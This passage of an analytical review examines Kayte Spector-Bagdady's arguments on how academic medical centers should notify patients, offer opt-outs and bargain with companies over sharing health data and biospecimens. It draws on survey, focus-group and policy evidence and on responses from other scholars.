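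The sample also favored the hospital, since respondents were mostly White and well educated and had all signed up to hear about research. Fans of the university's sports teams were more likely to trust the medical center, so some of that trust may have had little to do with how the center handles data.

The team's three focus groups (33 people in all) saw material about commercial profit in a draft web page and the excerpt from the clinical consent form. Most participants remained positive or ambivalent about Michigan Medicine, but they disliked the idea of others profiting, and many were surprised or dismayed that nobody was asking their permission. Most said they wouldn't go elsewhere for care, but that may not mean they accepted the policy, since one pointed out how much it costs to leave a hospital that your insurance covers. Another objected that putting the disclosure in the clinical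 form is coercive, because patients must sign that form to get treatment.

Notice can also fail because people miss or misunderstand it. Several people found the consent excerpt hard to read, and one expected to read only three or four lines and miss the part about third parties. A few mistook the poster for an advertisement seeking volunteers. When the team asked survey respondents what they wanted to know, 72 percent chose who gets access, 67 percent how the hospital protects privacy, and 65 percent whether it sells their information. Only 28 percent wanted to know why the research was important, which was the poster's main message. The poster referred people to a web page for the rest, and half of those who saw the poster said they would visit the page.

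Spector-Bagdady had asked in her 2023 comment whether telling patients earlier would help maintain their trust when they later realized that a company had their specimens. In the survey, 95 percent of respondents said they would rather hear about research sharing from Michigan than from another source such as the news, which suggests that patients would at least prefer the disclosure. But the mock article was deliberately neutral, while real coverage often treats these deals as scandals. The authors thought a negative article would very likely have had a larger effect.

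She also asked whether notice would change how patients behave in the clinic. Before seeing any material, 17 percent of respondents said they had kept information from a clinician because of privacy concerns, and 8 percent said they had avoided care. The study didn't follow respondents to see whether notice made either more common. Even a small increase could matter, because a doctor who doesn't know about a patient's drug use or depression may prescribe the wrong treatment.

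### Letting patients refuse

An opt-out would address the focus groups' main complaint without requiring everyone's signature. How much it would hinder research depends on how many people used it. In *Research based on existing clinical data and biospecimens*, close to 90 percent of patients preferred either an opt-out or no information at all. Only one patient refused the use of health records, and none refused the use of specimens. If refusals were that rare, a hospital would lose almost nothing by allowing them. But those patients were asked about research in general, and Michigan's figures suggest that far more would refuse to share with companies.

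Supporters of notice alone face a dilemma. If few patients would opt out, there is little reason to forbid opting out, and if many would, the hospital is knowingly using material from many people who object. Spector-Bagdady could answer that even a modest number of refusals would skew a collection if they came mostly from certain groups. That is a serious reason to limit opt-outs for research of high public value, but a weak one for a company's routine product development.

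National evidence also suggests that people want more than information. Hagen's *Survey*, an article for the trade site MobiHealthNews, describes a 2020 study in which 3,539 US adults compared ways a company or other user might handle their digital health information. Consent increased their willingness to share the most, followed by the ability to delete data, regulatory oversight, and finally transparency, which is what notice without an opt-out offers.

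How a hospital offers the opt-out also matters. *Lessons from HeLa Cells* distinguishes the traditional kind, in which a brief mention may be buried in a treatment form, from one in which the hospital actively alerts patients. In *A trial of consent procedures for future research*, the control group had only a general hospital leaflet, and 73 percent of its respondents hadn't seen or didn't remember the information about tissue research. Informing patients directly, either with a request for consent or with a fuller opt-out procedure, took about a minute per patient, and most patients appreciated it. This weakens the claim that asking is unfeasible, although a minute is probably too short for a conversation that changes people's minds. A large hospital would also have to record and honor every answer.

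Software might do some of that work. In *We Need Granular Sharing of De-Identified Data—But Will Patients Engage?*, Lu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested the web prototype that Nguyen and Morse helped build, which lets patients make detailed choices about sharing their data. They interviewed 16 health-system leaders and surveyed 523 patients who had tried it. Both groups liked the added transparency and control. The leaders worried, much as Spector-Bagdady does, that patients' choices would damage research quality and make participation less equal. Patients cared more about whether the platform would protect them from risk and benefit them.

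The study offers encouraging evidence that patients want such choices, but it doesn't show whether consent would work at scale. Participants tried a prototype for a survey, whereas real users would have to return to it for years as new companies ask for data. A pilot of a specimen-tracking app gives a rough idea of real use. According to *Decentralized Biobanking Pathway to Precision Medicine*, 930 of 9,750 biobank members signed up within two months. That is a decent start for a new app, but more than nine in ten members had not joined. A hospital would still need a default for patients who never log in, and a default of sharing would make the system an opt-out one.

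Spector-Bagdady also left open whether notice would further marginalize groups that medicine has historically excluded. The evidence so far conflicts. The national study that Hagen described found no difference between Black and White respondents in willingness to share, but Black patients at Michigan were much more likely than White patients to decline to join the databank. Both findings could be right, because answering a survey about hypothetical sharing is different from giving blood to a particular hospital.

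Spector-Bagdady's NIH project on commercial sharing, which helped fund the poster study, was supposed to examine differences by race and ethnicity. But only 42 of the study's 480 respondents were Black and 28 were Hispanic or Latino. The team found no pattern by race or ethnicity and attributed this to how uniform the sample was. The project's broader findings on what patients of different races and ethnicities will accept do not appear to be public yet.

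## Bargaining power and institutional policy

Spector-Bagdady thinks academic medical centers bargain badly with companies, partly because individual researchers often negotiate alone. In articles from 2021 and 2025, she argued that the centers should bargain as institutions, using what companies want from them as leverage.

### Why companies can collect data more freely

*Governing secondary research use of health data and specimens* (Spector-Bagdady, 2021) argued that federal rules put academic medical centers at a disadvantage in building large collections. A geneticist with an NIH grant has to follow the Common Rule. If the grant pays for generating genetic data, NIH expects her to share them with other scientists. NIH also requires consent for genomic research on newly collected specimens, even de-identified ones, unless there are compelling scientific reasons for an exception. A company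 that sells ancestry tests and funds its own research generally faces none of these requirements, and its customers pay to send in their samples. One academic told Spector-Bagdady's team that such companies "leapfrog over everybody" because they don't have to keep applying for grants.

The federal rules are less strict than this contrast suggests. In *Data Sharing and Privacy and Consent Implications for the Collaboratory*, Spector-Bagdady (2021) pointed out that a review board can waive consent if, among other conditions, a study poses minimal risk and could not practicably go ahead otherwise. She was discussing trials that compare treatments within ordinary care. Patients in a trial with a waiver may not know they are in research, and researchers can still share their de-identified data afterwards. Academic researchers can therefore have more paperwork than a company without their patients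 knowing about the research.

Spector-Bagdady proposed that academic medical centers set their own standards for commercializing the data and specimens they generate, for using companies' data in their research, and for a minimum level of informed consent that would keep patients' data available for later work. By 2023 she was defending a policy of notifying patients who never join a study, without asking for their consent. Federal regulation was an unpromising alternative. According to her slides, about 1,520 of 2,000 public comments on the 2015 federal proposals discussed extending the rules to all biospecimens, and about 1,480 of those opposed it.

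In the 2021 article, Spector-Bagdady also argued that the more than $12 billion academic medical centers received in NIH funding gave them more negotiating power with companies than they were using. Companies benefit from this money indirectly. Of the academic papers her team found that used privately held genetic data, almost half cited NIH funding. Researchers spend such grants on staff time, data cleaning and analysis, and the company gets a published study that makes its database look reliable. A university could refuse to do this work on a company's data unless the contract let its researchers publish and share their results.

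NIH's genomic sharing policy covers data that federal money helps generate, but a company's database already exists, so the policy doesn't settle the matter. Spector-Bagdady (2020) wrote that it was unclear how individual contracts between universities and companies dealt with NIH's efforts to encourage sharing.

### The Heart Association's principles

Spector-Bagdady was first author of the American Heart Association's policy statement *Principles for Health Information Collection Sharing and Use* (2023), which presents six principles to guide the charity's work on public policy. Several are relevant to companies, as summarized by Whitsel (2023) in *Top Things to Know*. Anyone who collects health information should respect the people it came from, treat the information as a "valuable common resource," and tell patients about potential and actual future uses. Researchers, their institutions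 and publishers should make findings widely available, along with data good enough for others to check them. Federal law should provide a consistent baseline of protection.

The demand to disclose actual uses is the most specific. A line on a clinic form warning that companies may use records would not meet it, but Michigan's messages to volunteers about each new project probably would. The principle on access conflicts with any contract that lets a company keep the underlying data to itself. But the statement does not bind any hospital or company, and a lawyer would have to make its principles much more precise before putting them in a contract.

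### How universities' position weakened

By 2025, the federal money that Spector-Bagdady had wanted universities to use as leverage was shrinking. *The Genetic Data Market* reports that the Trump administration had canceled thousands of research grants to universities, worth about $11 billion. The losses included at least 160 clinical trials by June 2025, according to the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC, 2025). In Becker's Hospital Review's *NIH grants are vanishing. How are academic medical centers adjusting?*, leaders at six health systems said they were looking for other funders. The University of Utah's system, for example, was applying to industry and foundations.

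In advice to start-ups, Healthcare Law Insights (2026) described many academic medical centers as "hungry for new revenue streams." A hospital eager for new revenue will find it harder to turn down a poor offer.

Universities are also losing some of their advantage in data. Hospitals have had the best records because patients have a strong reason to share information with their doctors, and insurers often pay doctors to record it in detail. But companies increasingly collect their own. The data company IQVIA reports holding about 400 million anonymous patient records, and more than 337,000 health apps gather data directly from users. UnitedHealth, which owns a large insurer, acquired stakes in more than 100 outpatient surgery centers in one year. Commercial databases can also change owners. *The precarious future of consumer genetic privacy* (Ram, Prince and colleagues, 2025) describes the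 case of 23andMe, whose database changed owners after the company's 2025 bankruptcy.

Computing power matters more as researchers turn to machine learning. Analyzing large genetic databases this way depends on graphics processors, chips that carry out thousands of calculations at once, and AI companies have far more of them than universities do. Spector-Bagdady illustrated the gap by comparing Michigan's 300 processors with OpenAI's 16,000 at one site. Because OpenAI is one of the largest AI companies, the comparison has little bearing on a small biotechnology firm that wants tumor samples. It is more relevant to a hospital that hopes to train a large model on scans, doctors' notes and gene sequences together. OpenAI has committed $50 million in research funding to the university program that Michigan joined.

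One of Michigan's safeguards is to have companies run their analyses on the university's own computers where possible. A shortage of processors could also weaken this safeguard. If a project needs thousands of processors, the hospital will probably have to send the data elsewhere or give up the project.

Spector-Bagdady may concede too much about data, though. She cites a 2020 study in which over 70 percent of medical AI algorithms relied on data from California, Massachusetts and New York, and she attributes this mainly to the many academic medical centers in those states. A company with millions of insurance claims still lacks stored tumors matched to treatment records. Hospitals can withhold these matched samples and their researchers' expertise.

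### What researchers accept from companies

The evidence in *The Genetic Data Market* concerns data coming into universities, whereas the Michigan committee reviews data going out. Between 2020 and 2022, Spector-Bagdady and her colleagues interviewed 23 academic genetic researchers in the United States and surveyed almost 300 more. In the survey, 84 percent worked with government genetic databases and 21 percent with private ones, so some used both.

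Her team published the survey's findings on database holders in March 2026 as *Differences Between Government, Consortium, and Private Database Stewards*. Private holders generally imposed the most restrictions and were the least likely to let researchers release the full dataset when they finished. Yet more than half of respondents reported using federal funds for such research. Government holders were the least likely to demand approval of an article before submission, or to require co-authorship, which can let the holder influence how researchers interpret the data.

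These restrictions can prevent a paper from being published. One interviewee said that a journal had asked for the data behind a promising paper, the company had refused to release them, and the journal had rejected the paper.

Researchers cared more about easy access and a database's features, such as its size, than about limits on publishing and sharing later. This makes sense for someone who needs publications to keep a job. Government data may be free, but researchers sometimes have to supply their own storage, software and technical help. One user of UK Biobank, a large British collection, said that without such help "the answers turned out rubbish." A company that makes its data easy to use saves the researcher months of work, but much of the harm from its restrictions falls on other scientists, who can't check the findings or build on them.

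The survey complicates Spector-Bagdady's 2025 claim that academics were increasingly using private databases, for which she cited her team's count of papers from 2011 to 2017. The 2026 article describes a more recent shift from private databases to government and consortium ones. It suggests that researchers can favor quality because they usually have a choice of databases. If so, universities may need companies' genetic data less than *The Genetic Data Market* implies, and could bargain harder. Federal cuts might reverse this if government databases deteriorate.

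Spector-Bagdady's main example of a problem that individual researchers can't solve is the lack of diversity in genetic databases. People of European ancestry make up about 80 percent of global databases for genome-wide association studies, which search many people's DNA for variants linked to a disease. None of the 23 interviewees raised diversity when asked how they chose a database, but the vast majority of survey respondents said they wanted to work with data from people of other ancestries. She thinks researchers don't look for diverse data because they don't expect to find any.

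The survey found no association between researchers' race, ethnicity, gender or seniority and whether they worked with non-European populations. Spector-Bagdady concludes that the available data and the pressure to publish drive these choices, and that institutions have to change both. The inference is reasonable, but a survey can't rule out other causes. The survey also found that private, government and consortium databases all had too few people of non-European ancestry, with no significant difference between them, so tougher contracts with companies would address only part of the problem.

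### Withholding expertise

Spector-Bagdady argues that expertise is universities' strongest remaining bargaining tool. Companies that work with academics learn new methods, find patients for trials and gain credibility. 23andMe, for example, relied on questionnaires in which customers reported their own health, and regulators were at first skeptical of using such data to support new drugs. Publishing with academics in leading journals helped show that the data were useful. That matters to a company hoping to sell drug makers access to its data, as 23andMe did in a $60 million deal with Genentech in 2015.

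Suppose a geneticist needs one more major paper before her tenure review. A company offers her a large database if she agrees to let it review her manuscript and never to release the data. She will probably sign, and if she refuses, the company can ask a colleague at her university. If the university bans such contracts, the company can't turn to the colleague either, so it has to change its terms or do without that university's researchers.

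The company could still go to another university with looser rules. To prevent that, universities would have to act together, which is difficult. NIH once tried to get them to agree on common contracts for transferring research materials, but even NIH-funded institutions use the templates less than it had hoped. Competing hospitals that set joint terms could also face antitrust questions, which Spector-Bagdady doesn't discuss.

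Expertise is also harder to withhold than specimens, because a hospital's geneticists can move to another university or take a job at the company. A strict policy might give some of them a reason to leave.

### The bans on drug sales representatives

Spector-Bagdady cites a precedent for institutional action. In the early 2000s, Yale, Stanford, the University of Pennsylvania and the University of California, Davis banned drug companies' sales representatives from campus in quick succession, and many other hospitals followed. According to the study she cites, by Larkin and colleagues, doctors at academic medical centers then prescribed promoted drugs less and unpromoted drugs, which were often cheaper generics, more.

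A 2026 review, *Mapping the Influence of Commercial Detailing on Prescribing Decisions*, describes this as a direct causal link, though the study's title refers only to an "association." The policies also varied. *Doctors’ Conflict-of-Interest; What it Looks Like and What to do About it* describes the rules at these universities as bans on gifts such as pens, mugs and meals. Restrictions may also have had a drawback. In a systematic review, *Barriers and facilitators to the uptake of new medicines into clinical practice*, organizations and areas that restricted drug marketing took up new medicines more slowly. Whether that harmed patients depends on how much better the new medicines were.

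The bans show that a few prominent hospitals can change common practice without waiting for Congress. But a hospital that turned away sales representatives gave up lunches and free samples, while one that turns down a data deal may lose research money, computing time or a database its scientists need. A company that wants 10,000 patient records can also often get them elsewhere, whereas a drug company that wanted to influence Stanford's doctors couldn't do so by visiting another hospital. Finally, researchers could measure the bans' effect on prescriptions, but there is no equally simple way to measure whether a data contract served the public.

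Contracts for clinical trials are a closer comparison, and they are less encouraging. In the early 2000s, a Duke University team examined academic medical centers' agreements with the companies that sponsored trials. Medical journals' standards called for authors to have access to the data behind their papers. Duke Health reported that at the median center, only 1 percent of agreements required that authors reporting on multicenter trials have independent access to all the data, compared with 50 percent for institutions that coordinated such trials. Hospitals with a larger role in a trial therefore secured this basic scientific protection more often, which supports Spector-Bagdady's point about leverage, but most hospitals failed to secure it. Medical Ethics Advisor's *Duke* proposed remedies that included agreement among medical school deans and a standard research contract, which are close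 to the collective action she now recommends.

Policies also work only if people know about them. Fewer than half of the clinical researchers interviewed at Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco could describe their institutions' conflict-of-interest policies. Data-sharing rules might be even less familiar, since many hospitals don't seem to have any.

### Universities as regulators

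Spector-Bagdady calls self-governance "roundly ineffective" in commercial health data sharing, yet she relies on universities to govern their own deals. These positions don't quite contradict each other, because a university that sets terms for a company is regulating someone else. The critics she quotes were writing about companies, which profit from collecting data and have little reason to restrain themselves.

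A university that sets its own policy on sharing patient data and biospecimens with companies is regulating itself, because it profits from the deals, as Michigan can by charging market value. Its policy can stop one researcher from accepting bad terms, but it can't do much about a university president who wants the money. Spector-Bagdady warns that academics can become as biased as industry when they take its money. As federal funding falls, universities will depend more on companies, which gives them a stronger reason to approve doubtful projects just as she asks them to be stricter.

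Outside checks, such as patients on the review committee or published contracts, would help. Spector-Bagdady doubts that federal legislation will come soon. She also expects NIH to have less influence as its grants to universities shrink. Without outside enforcement, her proposal depends on the integrity of each university's leaders.

She also leaves the content of the policies outside the article's scope and refers readers to other work, including the Heart Association statement. This makes the proposal hard to assess, since a company might readily promise to respect patients but refuse to release its data. A policy for the geneticist's contract would have to specify whether the company can delay her paper, which data she can give to other scientists, and who pays to recruit people of non-European ancestry. Each demand requires a concession, and a university that insists on all of them may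 get no deal. Michigan's preferred contract already bans re-identification and resale, but those terms protect patients' privacy and the university's ownership without making research more representative, which was the main purpose of bargaining in *The Genetic Data Market*.

### Responses from other scholars

The American Journal of Bioethics published the article with responses from other scholars. In their editorial, *ELSIcon2024*, Dolan, Cho and Lee (2025) counted 22 commentaries on the issue's three main articles.

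Lenarczyk, Smith and Price (2025), in *The European Health Data Space as a Compass for Academic/Industry Collaborations*, called Spector-Bagdady's proposal timely and attractive but were wary of expecting too much, or too much certainty, from industry. Price had also co-written the Heart Association statement, so the two sides share many principles. The European Health Data Space is a European Union law under which public bodies grant researchers and companies access to health data for approved purposes. Under such a system, a hospital has less need to bargain over access, and a company can't avoid the rules by choosing a more desperate hospital. But it requires legislation, which Spector-Bagdady thinks the United States is unlikely to pass.

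Labrecque, Lawson and colleagues argued for better genetic data infrastructure in *When 'More Isn't More'* (2025). The researcher survey gives some support to that priority. Respondents named the time it takes to share data as the biggest barrier to contributing to government databases, and incomplete data as the biggest problem in using them. Fixing these problems would make researchers less dependent on companies, which might improve universities' bargaining position without new contract rules.

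Walker also responded in *Governing Academic–Industry Genomic Partnerships for the Public Interest in a Corporatized Academy* (2025). For *Diversity, profit, control* (2022), Walker interviewed people in the genomics industry, who worried about the lack of diversity in genetic data, control over data, and prices and profits. Some people inside companies may therefore welcome the terms Spector-Bagdady wants universities to demand. The "corporatized academy" in Walker's title is a harder problem for Spector-Bagdady, because a university that behaves like a company may not use its bargaining power for the public's benefit.

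Spector-Bagdady does not appear to have published a reply. She would probably accept much of the warning about industry, since her article quotes the ethicist Jonathan Marks's view that companies may contribute to the common good but are not its "guardians." She has not explained what would keep universities acting as guardians when they need the companies' money.
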